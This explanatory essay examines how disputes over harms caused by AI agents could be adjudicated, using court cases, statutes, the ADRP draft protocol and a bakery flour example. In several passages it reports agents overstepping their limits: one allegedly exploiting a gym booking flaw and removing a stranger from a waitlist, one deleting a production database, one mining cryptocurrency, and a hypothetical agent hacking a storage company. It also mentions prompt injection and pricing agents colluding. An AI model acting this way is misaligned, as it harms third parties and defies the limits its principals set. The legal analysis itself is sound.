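# How disputes over harms caused by AI agents could be fairly adjudicated

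## AI agents, the people behind them and the bodies that hear complaints

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as buying goods, sending messages, writing code or making bookings, with little step-by-step supervision. An agent may order the wrong thing, delete a file its user needed or harm someone who has never heard of it. The people involved may then disagree about what happened, whether it counts as a failure and who should pay. In adjudication, someone outside the dispute hears both sides and decides. Legal systems have long handled disputes over careless employees and faulty machines this way. Agents are like both, because they are software that people buy or rent, but they work from instructions in ordinary language and choose many of the steps themselves.

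In 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, brought together more than twenty members of the country's legal community to discuss who is responsible for AI agents. In IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), they reported no consensus on what defines an agent but described its usual parts. A large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, plans the work, and tools, which are mostly ordinary software, carry it out. The user gives a goal, and the model breaks it into steps. It picks a tool for the first step, such as a web search, a database query or a click on a page, then uses the result to pick the next, changing course if an attempt fails. Unlike a chatbot's answer, which has no effect until a person acts on it, an agent's tool call can change a booking or a bank balance immediately.

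Businesses use agents for coding, customer service and scheduling, and individuals use personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which by default has broad control of its user's device. IMDA's examples of problems include a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and another that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

### The people around an agent

A small case from Australia involves most of the parties to such disputes. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's model Claude, to book him into a popular morning gym class. The agent exploited a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waitlist, which Andrew had not asked it to do. The story comes from press reports,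 and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* uses the word "allegedly" in describing it.

Andrew is the principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. Anthropic is the developer, the company that made the model. The gym is the merchant, the business the agent dealt with. The person who lost a place on the waitlist is a stranger, someone who is harmed by an agent and had no contract with anyone behind it. If that person complains, they become the claimant, and whoever has to answer the complaint is the respondent.

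The deployer is harder to identify. This is the company that put an agent built on the model into use, as an airline does when it adds a booking assistant to its website. Andrew's case has no obvious deployer, except perhaps Andrew himself. IMDA's group considered whether an imaginary user called Alice became a deployer by setting an agent's goals and limits, but in the end classed her as a user. The group's longer list of participants separates the firm that builds an agent from the business that uses it, and adds the makers of tools and of the platforms on which others build. One company may have several of these roles. Open models make responsibility even harder to assign. Axios asks which party should pay if a business builds an agent on a free model in a rented cloud and the agent harms another company.

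### Why the agent cannot be the respondent

In almost every legal system, a claimant has to attribute harm caused by an AI agent to a person or company, because only a legal person (a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises) can owe a duty, face a lawsuit or pay damages. An AI agent has no legal personality and, as Solicitors Journal points out, cannot own property. It may have the use of a payment card or a cryptocurrency wallet, but the money belongs to somebody else, so a judgment against the agent would leave the claimant with nothing to collect.

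The word "agent" can mislead here, because in law it means a legal person whom another, the principal, authorises to deal with third parties. IMDA's group looked only briefly at whether the rules on such agents could extend to software. A claimant also cannot apply vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer answer for an employee's wrongs, to an AI agent. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of practitioners and academics, addressed this in a non-binding statement of July 2026. According to a summary by the technology-law society SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded that AI cannot incur liability under English law, so nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system as such. An employer may still answer for a human employee who used AI carelessly. If Andrew had sent a human assistant who broke into the booking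 system, the assistant would have been a possible respondent. Software cannot be one, so the claimant must find some fault, promise or legal responsibility that belongs to one of the people or companies around it.

Contract law addressed a version of this problem early. Under section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for American states to enact, the electronic agents of two parties may form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent may also form a contract with a human being. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act.

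In their official comments, the drafters called an electronic agent a tool and reasoned that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results, since the tool has no will of its own. They said the intention that a contract requires comes from how people program and use the machine. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs able to act autonomously and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

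So a principal whose agent has bought the wrong goods cannot escape the contract merely because no human saw the order. But section 14 provides only that a contract "may" arise, and other law determines its terms and any relief for a mistake. The Act does let a human being avoid the effect of certain mistakes made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent offered no chance to correct them. The drafters generally left errors by the electronic agent itself to the ordinary law of mistake. The Act also applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, so it does not help a person who has lost a place on a waitlist.

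*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a Canadian small-claims body, concerned what a company's software told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to another page of the site, where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the week, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt claimed 880 Canadian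 dollars.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, a chatbot included, and did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. That phrase, which sounds like the airline's plea, is his reading of it. He called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, he reasoned, and the company was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or from a chatbot. He found negligent misrepresentation, which here meant a failure to take reasonable care that statements to a customer were accurate, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The fares and taxes that he listed actually come to $670.88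 in damages. Two slips of addition cost Moffatt $20.)

A small-claims decision like this one does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information and did not book or cancel anything. The case was also unusually easy to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so nobody needed to establish what the software had done or why. A stranger harmed by an agent will seldom have a screenshot of the step that mattered. Air Canada also provided no information about the nature of its chatbot and no copy of the contract terms it relied on, and Rivers held that it had not proved its contractual defence.

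California has since turned the point about separate responsibility into a statute. Under AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The effective date is 1 January 2026, according to the privacy organisation EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The prohibition is narrow and does not by itself make anyone liable. A defendant may still present evidence that its conduct did not cause the harm or that the harm was unforeseeable. It may also point to the fault of any other person or entity, so a developer can still blame the deployer, who can in turn blame the user.

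Three months before the reports about Andrew, IMDA's group published an example of how that might happen, and it closely resembles those reports. Alice tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Her details are stored with a cloud storage company whose service is down for maintenance. She has told the agent to ask before any high-impact step, but she is asleep and the class may fill up, so the agent breaks into the storage company's servers. The break-in disrupts the company's business and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. Alice can say she gave a sensible instruction. The company that sold her the agent can point to terms of use under which she is responsible for whatever the agent does. The developer can say it never chose this use of its model.

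Contract law does little to settle this for the victims. Usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it or owe anything under it, so the terms Alice accepted may divide liability between her and the seller without settling what either of them owes the storage company or its customers. Those claimants would probably turn to negligence, and would have to show that a particular respondent owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused their loss. Most of IMDA's group thought existing law could handle many such cases, though with serious practical difficulties for claimants, especially consumers. Solicitors Journal found no court decision that directly addressed the question. It is still largely unsettled which of the people behind an agent should answer for the harm, though the rule that agents themselves are not parties is about as settled as anything in this field.

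### Where a complaint can go

A claimant who has picked a respondent still needs somebody to hear the complaint. For a purchase, the cheapest place to start is usually the complaint desk of the platform where it happened, whose staff or software can refund a buyer or suspend a seller. A buyer who paid by card can also ask the bank that issued it for a chargeback, which reverses the payment, though the merchant may contest the reversal under the card network's rules. A mediator is a neutral person who helps the two sides reach a settlement but cannot impose one. An arbitrator can impose a private decision because the parties agreed to accept it, often in a standard contract made long before the dispute.

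The other bodies draw their authority from the state. A small-claims tribunal decides claims for modest sums by a simplified procedure. The one that heard Moffatt's claim is typical. A single member decided the case without an oral hearing, Moffatt had no lawyer, and the tribunal was free to consider evidence that a court might exclude. An ordinary court can take larger and more complicated claims and can compel people to produce documents, but it is much more expensive. A regulator investigates whether a company broke the rules for its industry. It usually punishes a breach with a fine, which does not necessarily compensate anyone. Since August 2026, for example, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching their duties under the EU's AI Act.

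The arrangements vary by country and by contract, but the usual pattern is this:

| Body | Who pays for it | Who appoints the decision-maker | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform complaint desk | The platform, out of its revenue | The platform | Over the money and accounts it controls; the parties can often still go elsewhere |
| Card chargeback | Banks and the card network; the merchant often pays a fee | The card issuer decides first; the network can rule if the banks disagree | It binds the banks on the payment; buyer and merchant may still sue |
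| Mediation | The parties, often in equal shares | The parties choose a mediator, who decides nothing | Only if the parties sign a settlement |
| Arbitration | The parties; in consumer cases the company often pays most | The parties, or an institution that their contract names | Yes; courts normally enforce the award |
| Small-claims tribunal | The public, plus a modest filing fee | The state | Yes, usually with the force of a court order |
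| Court | The public, plus court fees and the parties' own lawyers | The state | Yes, subject to appeal |
| Regulator | The public, or a levy on the industry | The state | Yes, on the company, subject to appeal |

Platforms and card issuers resolve complaints quickly and inexpensively for the claimant, but they serve people who already have an account or a disputed payment. Arbitration requires an agreement. As far as the reports show, the person who lost their place on the gym's waitlist had bought nothing from Andrew and had no agreement with him or Anthropic. That person could complain to the gym, which did not send the agent, or take a claim over one missed class to a small-claims tribunal, with little evidence except that the place had disappeared. The records of how it disappeared would be on Andrew's device, in the gym's booking system and perhaps with Anthropic.

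## What it means to say that an agent failed

Suppose the person who lost a place on the gym's waitlist obtained every record that Andrew, the gym and Anthropic hold. The records might show exactly when the agent removed the person's name and what flaw it used to do so. They would not show whether the agent had failed, because that depends on the standard used to judge it. The agent did fairly well by Andrew's standard, since he wanted a place in a popular class, but badly by the gym's rules.

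A dispute about an agent can be about what happened or about what was agreed. In a dispute about what happened, the parties disagree over which actions the agent took, when, and with what permission. In a dispute about what was agreed, they accept that the agent took the actions but disagree over whether those actions satisfied the contract or the mandate (the recorded instruction and limits that the principal gave the agent). For example, good records can prove a baker wrong if she says her agent never placed an order, but somebody has to decide what she asked for if she says it placed the wrong one.

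### The usual flour

Suppose a bakery's owner tells her purchasing agent to reorder "the usual flour, up to $600". For a year she has bought the same order from the same wholesaler: twenty 50-pound bags of one mill's bread flour, with 13 per cent protein, for $560. This week the wholesaler has none. Its ordering system offers twenty bags from another mill, with 11 per cent protein, for $580, and the agent accepts. The flour arrives on time, but its lower protein makes weaker dough, and the owner throws away two days of flat sourdough before she reads the label. She wants a refund and compensation for the lost bread. The wholesaler refuses because its system described the substitute accurately and her agent accepted it.

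Every log in this case is complete and every signature is valid.

| What the records prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| The owner's instruction was "the usual flour, up to $600" | Whether "usual" meant this mill's flour, any bread flour, or any flour that makes the same bread |
| The wholesaler offered a named substitute, and the agent accepted it | Whether the agent had permission to accept a substitute at all |
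| The price was $580 | Whether "up to $600" only capped the price of the usual flour or also let the agent spend that much on another |
| The wholesaler had sold this bakery the same flour for a year | Whether it should have checked with a person before shipping something else |
| The bags match the order | Whether flour that matches the order is good enough for the bread this bakery makes |

More logging would not settle the issues in the right-hand column. A signature on the instruction proves that the owner gave it, which she has never denied. An adjudicator deciding what "usual" meant would look at what she did the last time the flour ran out, whether bakers in the area routinely take substitutes, and how the agent's seller described its handling of them. These are also facts, and the parties may well dispute them, but a log of one transaction would not normally include them because they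 concern the business relationship.

A completed payment does not necessarily show that the buyer agreed to everything attached to the purchase. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out in *Contracting by Agent* that a payment authorisation may show only that the payment system recognised the transaction, and an automated click may show only that a purchase took place. The more discretion the agent had over products and substitutes, the harder it is to tell whether the buyer agreed to all the terms.

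Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), under which a user signs a record of what the agent may buy, has a category close to this one. Its list of common disputes separates a wrong item that the user approved in the final basket from one that the agent bought by itself, against the user's signed instruction. For the unapproved purchase, AP2 suggests comparing the instruction with the basket as evidence. That comparison would take only arithmetic if the agent had spent $650, but with "the usual flour", the whole dispute is about whether the basket matches the instruction.

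The answer may also depend on whom the owner is claiming against. She could have a valid complaint against the company that sold her the agent, because the agent exceeded its mandate, and still owe the wholesaler for the flour. The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may adopt if they wish, comes from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law. Under it, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An unexpected outcome is not enough by itself to change this. However, an optional article stops the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The bakery would point to a year of identical orders. The wholesaler would reply that bakeries take substitutes every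 week, and that anyone who leaves the buying to software should expect it to do the same. Both arguments are reasonable even if the logs are accurate.

### ADRP and its two classes of dispute

In *ADRP*, Stone (2026) tries to build this distinction into software. ADRP, the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, is a set of message formats and rules for disputes over transactions between two principals' agents. Ben Stone works at SwarmSync.AI, which would also publish the protocol's first list of approved arbitrators. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may post with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Stone's first version appeared in April 2026, and a revision dated 4 September expires on 8 March 2027. The IETF's status page lists the draft as an individual submission with no publication stream, so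 it is one vendor's proposal and not an IETF standard.

Stone's premise is that a verified record of an agent's actions does not establish that those actions satisfied the mandate. ADRP therefore has two classes of dispute. A program decides "cryptographic" disputes from the signed records, while "semantic" disputes go to arbitrators (for smaller sums, a panel of AI systems). Whoever files a dispute picks one of nine claim codes. The right-hand column applies each code to the bakery.

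| Claim code | Class | Allegation | A version with flour |
|---|---|---|---|
| bundle_integrity | Cryptographic | The record is broken or a signature is invalid | Someone altered the order log |
| mandate_scope | Cryptographic | The agent acted outside its mandate | The agent spent $650 |
| token_authority | Cryptographic | The agent's credentials were no longer valid | The owner had cancelled the agent's access the day before |
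| timestamp_skew | Cryptographic | The recorded times are in an impossible order | The acceptance has an earlier time than the offer |
| oracle_contradiction | Cryptographic | Outside data contradict the record | The carrier has no trace of the delivery |
| quality_mismatch | Semantic | The goods fail the agreed checks | The order required 13 per cent protein and the bags have 11 |
| spec_ambiguity | Semantic | The criteria are missing, vague or contradictory | Nobody defined "usual" |
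| timing_breach | Semantic | The delivery missed its deadline | The flour came a week late |
| fitness_for_purpose | Semantic | The goods comply formally but do not suit the buyer's purpose | The flour matches the order and the bread is flat |

Stone would have buyers attach acceptance criteria to each order, in a form a computer can check, to keep disputes away from arbitrators. A criterion can be a text pattern that a field must match, a required structure for the delivered data, a small fixed program that tests the deliverable, or a note that a human must review the result. If every automatic check passes, the dispute is resolved automatically. If the checks are missing or call for human review, the dispute goes to arbitration.

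For the bakery, one line requiring the usual product code would have been enough, since the substitute would have failed that check immediately. But the owner would have had to think of it beforehand, and people who ask for "the usual" are generally trying to avoid spelling out the details. Stone proposes a compulsory helper that turns plain English into checks, though the draft does not specify how it would work. The helper would have to interpret "usual" before the purchase, with less information than an arbitrator has afterwards. If it misinterpreted the word, the checks would approve the wrong flour. The draft records two dissenting estimates of the chance that a typical mandate would contain good enough criteria, one of 25 per cent and the other of 35 to 45 per cent. These are guesses, and the draft requires a 90-day trial before general release.

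The classes are also harder to separate than the table suggests, especially for breach of mandate scope. In the April version, Stone listed mandate_scope as cryptographic, which barred it from arbitration, but a conversion table a few paragraphs later put the same code among the semantic disputes. The September revision dropped that table, but the conflict remains in *ATXN*, a companion draft on the transactions themselves, where Stone (2026) still treats a dispute over scope as a disagreement about terms for an arbiter to decide.

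This looks like a drafting slip, but it would be difficult to put right, because a mandate's scope usually has parts of both kinds. A program can tell whether $580 is less than $600. It cannot tell whether another mill's flour is the usual flour unless somebody has already defined the term. If the owner filed under mandate_scope, a program might check the price, find it within the limit and reject her claim without anyone having considered what she meant. Under spec_ambiguity, the same complaint would reach an arbitrator. Stone expects people to exploit this boundary and requires software to check each claim's class against its evidence, but that check has to draw the same difficult line. The companion draft calls machine-checkable scope its most fragile assumption, "assumed by 9 of 10 panel agents and demonstrated by 0". (The panel was a brainstorming session among what appear to be AI agents,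 with names such as Archaeologist and EpistemicAuditor.)

ADRP follows the usual rule that agents are not parties. An agent may send a flag, a short notice that something seems wrong, but only a principal, or a delegate the principal has authorised in advance, may file a dispute. The bakery's agent could flag the unfamiliar product code, and for an order of this size the owner would have 72 hours to act on the flag before it lapsed. Filing would cost her 10 per cent of the order, or $58, which she would recover if she won. The period for disputing an order under $1,000 is also 72 hours, after which an undisputed order counts as approved. If she first opened the bags on the fifth day, she would have no claim under the protocol, even if her argument about the word "usual" was good.

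Stone supports the design with the claim that about 40 per cent of cases at Kleros, an online service where paid anonymous jurors decide disputes, are about ambiguous specifications rather than whether something happened. The draft cites only Kleros's home page for this, and there seems to be no published count of cases behind it. The April version credits the draft's "empirical base-rate floor" to Archaeologist, one of the panel agents, so the number may have come from a language model rather than from data. Kleros does advise people who set up a new court on its service to anticipate ambiguous situations and give jurors guidance on them, which suggests that ambiguity is a familiar problem there but doesn't show what share of cases it accounts for. The argument for separating the two kinds of dispute is good without the figure, which is too poorly supported to use in planning a caseload.

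### Harder cases

Suppose the owner writes a more precise mandate next time: the mill's product code, twenty bags, no substitutes, up to $600. The agent finds this order for $540, but the seller takes three weeks to deliver and the bakery has only four days of flour left. The agent followed the mandate exactly, but most people would still say it failed, since the obvious point of reordering flour is not to run out. An adjudicator who agreed would be adding a term the owner never wrote. Courts add terms to contracts when they are too obvious to need stating, but they do so cautiously.

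The complaint would be far weaker against the seller, which delivered what it promised when it promised. Under American sales law, a seller implicitly promises that goods will suit the buyer's particular purpose only if it had reason to know that purpose and to know that the buyer was relying on its judgement. So if anyone is responsible for the three-week wait, it is probably the company behind the agent. FBT Gibbons describes a worse case, in which a household agent buys a good replacement product, but the terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription.

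ADRP has a code for literal compliance, fitness_for_purpose, but its rules conflict about how to handle such disputes. One rule sends all semantic disputes to arbitration. Another automatically resolves a dispute when the delivery passes every check, as a delivery that is "formally compliant but unfit" would.

An agent may also be deceived while following a sensible mandate. The wholesaler's page might describe the 11 per cent flour as identical to the bakery's usual brand, or a third party might plant text on the page that the agent treats as an instruction (prompt injection). The log would accurately record that the agent read the text and placed the order. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) would put responsibility on the recipient. It draws on Promise Theory, an account of cooperation in which each actor can make promises only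 about its own behaviour, so whoever receives something chooses whether to rely on it. If a tool returns false results, the agent should reject them. The agent's owner answers for the agent, and the end user has final responsibility for having used the whole chain.

Burgess's reasoning is somewhat persuasive as an account of who could have stopped the error, but as a rule for deciding disputes it would let dishonest sellers mislead agents and leave buyers with the losses. The law of misrepresentation generally protects the person who was misled. Air Canada, for example, had to pay for what its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, although he could have read the correct page. Burgess's reasoning is more persuasive where a third party planted the text and nobody can find that person. The bakery and the wholesaler are then both innocent, and it becomes reasonable to ask whether the agent's deployer took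 ordinary precautions against a known kind of attack. Burgess also accepts that proof of negligent policies on either side could shift the blame.

When an instruction is careless, the principal could most easily have prevented the trouble. In Stone's worked example, a small business sends an agent to book a $250 hotel room in "Portland" without naming the state. The agent books a room in Portland, Maine, but the business wanted Portland, Oregon. The mandate has no acceptance criteria. The business files a claim for poor quality, and the arbitrators decide that the real problem is an ambiguous specification. They call the agent's choice reasonable, return $175 to the business and leave $75 with the hotel's side. The business also forfeits half of its $25 filing fee.

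It is not obvious why the hotel's side should lose 70 per cent of the price, since nothing in the example suggests that the hotel did anything except accept a booking. Under UNCITRAL's optional article, it could probably have kept the money, because a hotel in Maine has no reason to suspect that a guest meant Oregon. The flour wholesaler is in a weaker position because it had received identical orders for a year. Asking what the other side could have known seems a better way to allocate the loss here than an even-looking split, though a split may be quicker to reach in a dispute over $250.

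The business can fairly reply that it bought an agent to handle such details, and that a competent assistant would have asked which Portland. Under AP2, a merchant can also ask. If it finds an instruction too vague, it may require the user to return and choose, as when three kinds of concert seat all fit the request. But asking can lose sales, and AP2 leaves merchants to weigh that risk against the risk of unhappy customers.

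AP2 also makes it harder to decide who was careless, because when a user will be absent, the instruction they sign describes their intent as the agent understood it. The bakery's owner might say "the usual flour", see "bread flour, 1,000 pounds, up to $600" on her phone, and approve it while serving a customer. The 11 per cent flour would then arguably satisfy the mandate. The mistake would be in the agent's paraphrase, and the evidence of what she said might be in an unsigned conversation. Stone acknowledges in a companion draft that a mandate that a language model wrote and the principal never intended still passes every cryptographic test.

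The last of these cases has several agents and no obvious culprit. Suppose the wholesaler's agent may replace a flour with another if their protein contents are within one percentage point. It has no 13 per cent flour for the bakery, so it orders 12 per cent flour from another company's warehouse. That company's agent follows the same rule and, having no 12 per cent flour, ships 11 per cent. The bakery's agent accepts whatever the wholesaler labels an approved equivalent. Each company can show that its agent followed a reasonable rule, but nobody compared the 11 per cent flour that the warehouse shipped with the 13 per cent flour that the bakery wanted.

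Anita Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2026, explains why existing rules fit this badly. The rules on makers of component parts assume that somebody chose the parts in advance, but one agent may pick another during the task. An employer's liability depends on a principal who authorised the work, but perhaps no human chose this combination of agents. A claimant could sue all the companies as joint wrongdoers, but would have to show what each contributed, and most such systems keep no adequate record of what passed between the agents. California's ban on blaming the AI's autonomy does not help to decide which of the three companies is responsible.

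Srinivasan calls this lack of traceability the crux, and would require a log at every handoff with the instructions, the outputs and the identity of each agent's developer. The flour case suggests that logs would solve only half of the problem. Complete logs would show 13 per cent becoming 12 and then 11, but the three companies could agree on all of it and still refuse to pay. Somebody must also decide whose job it was to compare the final figure with the original. Srinivasan proposes that legislators could make the companies jointly liable, divide the loss by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption would help the claimant by providing one company to start with, but in the flour case it is not clear which agent was coordinating.

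Agents may also cause a loss together without any handoff between them. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, warns that agents which each behave acceptably can drift into collusion that an audit of any single agent would miss. For example, sellers' pricing agents might settle on high prices without being told to. The paper is a preliminary working paper from a foundation promoting its own blockchain, so it is better evidence that people worry about such collusion than that it is common.

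### Failure without harm, and harm without failure

An agent can fail without causing harm. If the bakery's owner had read the label on delivery and the wholesaler had collected the bags for free, the agent would have made the same mistake, but there would have been no loss to repair. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a claimant usually recovers only a token sum for a breach of contract that caused no loss, and cannot win a negligence claim without actual damage. The agent's deployer still has reason to care about a harmless mistake, because the next customer may not read the label.

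Agents can also cause harm by doing as they are told. Suppose an owner instructs her agent to email every café in the city each morning until one of them orders bread. The agent does, and a café loses a customer's booking among the emails. Judged against its mandate, the agent did not fail. Stone's companion draft would hold the principal, here the owner, responsible for an authorised action carried out as specified. That seems right, but the café's complaint does not depend on what the owner wrote. It would have lost the same booking if she had told the agent to send one polite message and the agent had sent the daily emails anyway.

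A stranger's claim will usually rest on negligence, so the mandate is mainly evidence about which of the people behind the agent to pursue. Andrew's satisfaction with his gym classes would be no defence to a claim by the person from the waitlist. That person also could not use ADRP, which is open only to the two principals whose agents made the deal.

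## What makes an adjudication fair

The bakery's owner and the wholesaler may never agree on what "the usual flour" meant, but one of them will have to accept a decision they disagree with. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews psychological research which found that people who lose are more willing to accept a decision if they think the procedure was fair. The table applies the usual tests of a fair adjudication to the flour dispute.

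| Test | What it requires | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The ruling fits the facts and the law or contract | The arbitrator misreads the log and finds that the owner chose the 11 per cent flour herself |
| Impartiality | The decision-maker does not lean towards a side | The arbitrator thinks small businesses always exaggerate their losses |
| Independence | The decision-maker has no tie to a side | The wholesaler pays the arbitrator a yearly retainer |
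| A hearing | Each side can present its case and answer the other's | The owner first learns of the wholesaler's main evidence from the ruling |
| Reasons | The decision-maker explains the result | The whole ruling is "Claim denied" |
| Appeal | Somebody else can correct a serious mistake | The arbitrator awards $58 instead of $580, and nobody has the power to change it |
| Equal access to evidence | Both sides can see the records that matter | The agent's seller studies the full log and gives the owner a one-line summary |
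| Proportionate cost | Bringing the claim costs less than it is worth | Filing a $580 claim costs $700 |

No single test is enough. A coin toss is impartial, independent and almost free, but it is right only half the time and comes without reasons. The tests also depend on each other. If the ruling is just "Claim denied", the owner cannot tell whether she lost because of the word "usual" or because she failed to read the label, so she has little idea what to argue on appeal.

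### Impartiality, independence and luck

An arbitrator with a tie to the wholesaler may still decide every case on its merits, and one with no ties may still be biased, like a retired baker who distrusts all wholesalers. Independence is much easier to check than impartiality, because contracts and payments leave records and a person's leanings usually don't. Rules against ties therefore partly substitute for checking impartiality directly.

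*Forced Robot Arbitration* (Horton, 2024) describes a long-running argument about such ties. In American consumer arbitration, the company typically pays the arbitrator's fees and may bring many more cases, while the consumer will probably never return. Critics suspect that this influences arbitrators, perhaps unconsciously. Arbitrators who wanted to stay on ADRP's approved list would likewise have a reason to please the vendor that publishes it.

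Bias is a consistent tendency to favour one side, whereas random inconsistency means similar cases come out differently for no good reason. Suppose two arbitrators each decide 100 disputes between bakeries and flour wholesalers, and each gets 20 wrong. One makes all 20 mistakes in the wholesalers' favour, and the other makes ten in favour of each side. They are equally accurate, but only the first systematically moves money from bakeries to wholesalers.

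Independent mistakes and shared bias also need different remedies. If three arbitrators are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If all three share the same bias, the second and third add almost nothing, and an appeal to someone else with that bias doesn't help much either.

Researchers can sometimes detect bias without knowing who should have won each case. In *Are Litigation Outcome Disparities Inevitable?*, Mentovich, Prescott and Rabinovich-Einy compared court outcomes across groups of litigants. In face-to-face proceedings, outcomes varied with litigants' age and race, but not gender, after the researchers controlled for other differences. The disparities faded when proceedings moved online. This is consistent with judges having reacted to what they saw, but it doesn't show which rulings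 were wrong.

### Why accuracy is hard to measure

Researchers can measure an adjudicator's accuracy only if they know the right answers, and in contested cases they seldom do. In one eBay dispute, a buyer paid $142.99 for a BlackBerry phone and complained that the box had arrived empty. The arbitrator found that the buyer had eight open cases about empty boxes, all for similar items, and ruled for the seller. The inference was sensible, but nobody outside the dispute knows whether the box was empty.

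The case comes from *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (Tsurel, Doron and colleagues, 2020). They trained a program on 72,023 eBay conversations to predict who would win, and treated the human arbitrator's ruling as the "ground truth". The program's precision of 89 per cent and recall of 88 per cent therefore measure how well it reproduced those rulings. If the arbitrator was wrong about the phone, repeating the mistake would have counted as a correct prediction. A team leader expected that arbitrators would mostly agree with each other, but this cannot be tested with these data because only one arbitrator ruled on each case.

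A program's rate of agreement with human arbitrators does not, on its own, show how often the program is right. Suppose that every case has only two possible outcomes, that the arbitrators are right in 80 per cent of cases, and that the program agrees with them in 90 per cent. The program could be right in anywhere from 70 per cent of cases, if all its disagreements are new errors, to 90 per cent, if they all correct human errors. Some agreement is also possible without considering the evidence. Sellers won about 60 per cent of the eBay cases, so a program that always answered "seller" would have matched that many rulings.

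Researchers can get closer to the truth in disputes about what happened, for example by staging transactions and keeping the answers secret. Disputes about what was agreed are harder because there may be no hidden fact about whether "the usual flour" covered substitutes, only better and worse readings of the words and the history behind them. Agreement among careful adjudicators may then be the best measure available, though they could all share the assumptions of one trade.

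### When a claim is worth filing

A claimant who cares only about money should file if the chance of winning, multiplied by the amount at stake, exceeds the cost:

chance of winning × amount > cost of claiming

If the bakery's owner has a 60 per cent chance of recovering her $580, her claim is worth $348 on average, so she should spend at most that much on it, including the value of her time. At the same odds, a $60 claim is worth only $36. If she values her time at $20 an hour, a free complaint form that takes two hours costs her $40, so she should not pursue the $60.

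Refundable fees make claiming more worthwhile. If the winner recovers all the costs of claiming, the owner bears them only in the 40 per cent of cases that she loses, so it is worth spending up to $870 to pursue the $580 claim. But she has to pay the costs upfront, and tribunals often don't pay people for their own time. Jake Moffatt recovered $125 in tribunal fees from Air Canada, with nothing listed for the months of emails.

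Poor access to evidence also makes some claims too expensive to pursue. If the agent's seller withholds the log and the owner's chance of winning falls from 60 to 10 per cent, the most she should spend on the $580 claim falls from $348 to $58. The problem is worst for a stranger, who usually starts with the fewest records.

High costs can hurt honest respondents as well. Suppose a merchant has a 30 per cent chance of losing a $60 claim, which is an expected loss of $18. If defending the claim costs another $50, the expected total is $68, so the merchant does better to pay the $60 at once, even though the claim is probably bad.

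The consequences are larger when one fault causes many small losses. Suppose a defect in a shopping agent costs 100,000 users $60 each, and claiming would cost each of them $50. With the same 60 per cent chance of winning, each claim is worth only $36 on average, so none of them should file. The agent's seller then pays nothing for the $6 million they lost together, and claims give it no reason to spend even $100,000 fixing the defect. If one body could bring all the claims together with the same chance of winning, they would be worth $3.6 million, enough to pay for lawyers and experts. Agents probably make this problem more common, because thousands of copies of the same software can repeat a mistake that a careless human assistant would make once.

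A group lawsuit or a regulator can pool such losses, but some contracts require customers to arbitrate individually. Horton explains that since 2019, American lawyers have responded with "mass arbitrations", in which thousands of people file separate claims and the company becomes liable for the arbitrators' fees. If the fee were $1,000 a case, the company would owe $10 million in fees on 10,000 claims of $60 each, which total $600,000. Horton expects these fees to encourage companies to replace human arbitrators with AI. That could make a $60 claim worth filing for the first time, but it would also take away the leverage that the fees give customers.

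### What people perceive as fair

Researchers who cannot measure how accurate decisions are can still ask people whether a procedure seems fair. Sela (2016), in *Streamlining Justice*, tested designs for an online court in which people without lawyers deal with government agencies. The judge and the litigant exchanged text or video messages and did not have to be online at the same time. The judge's medium affected how fair the process seemed, whichever medium the litigants used. People responded best when the judge appeared on video and they replied in writing. They responded less well when both sides used text, which is the usual design, or when both used video.

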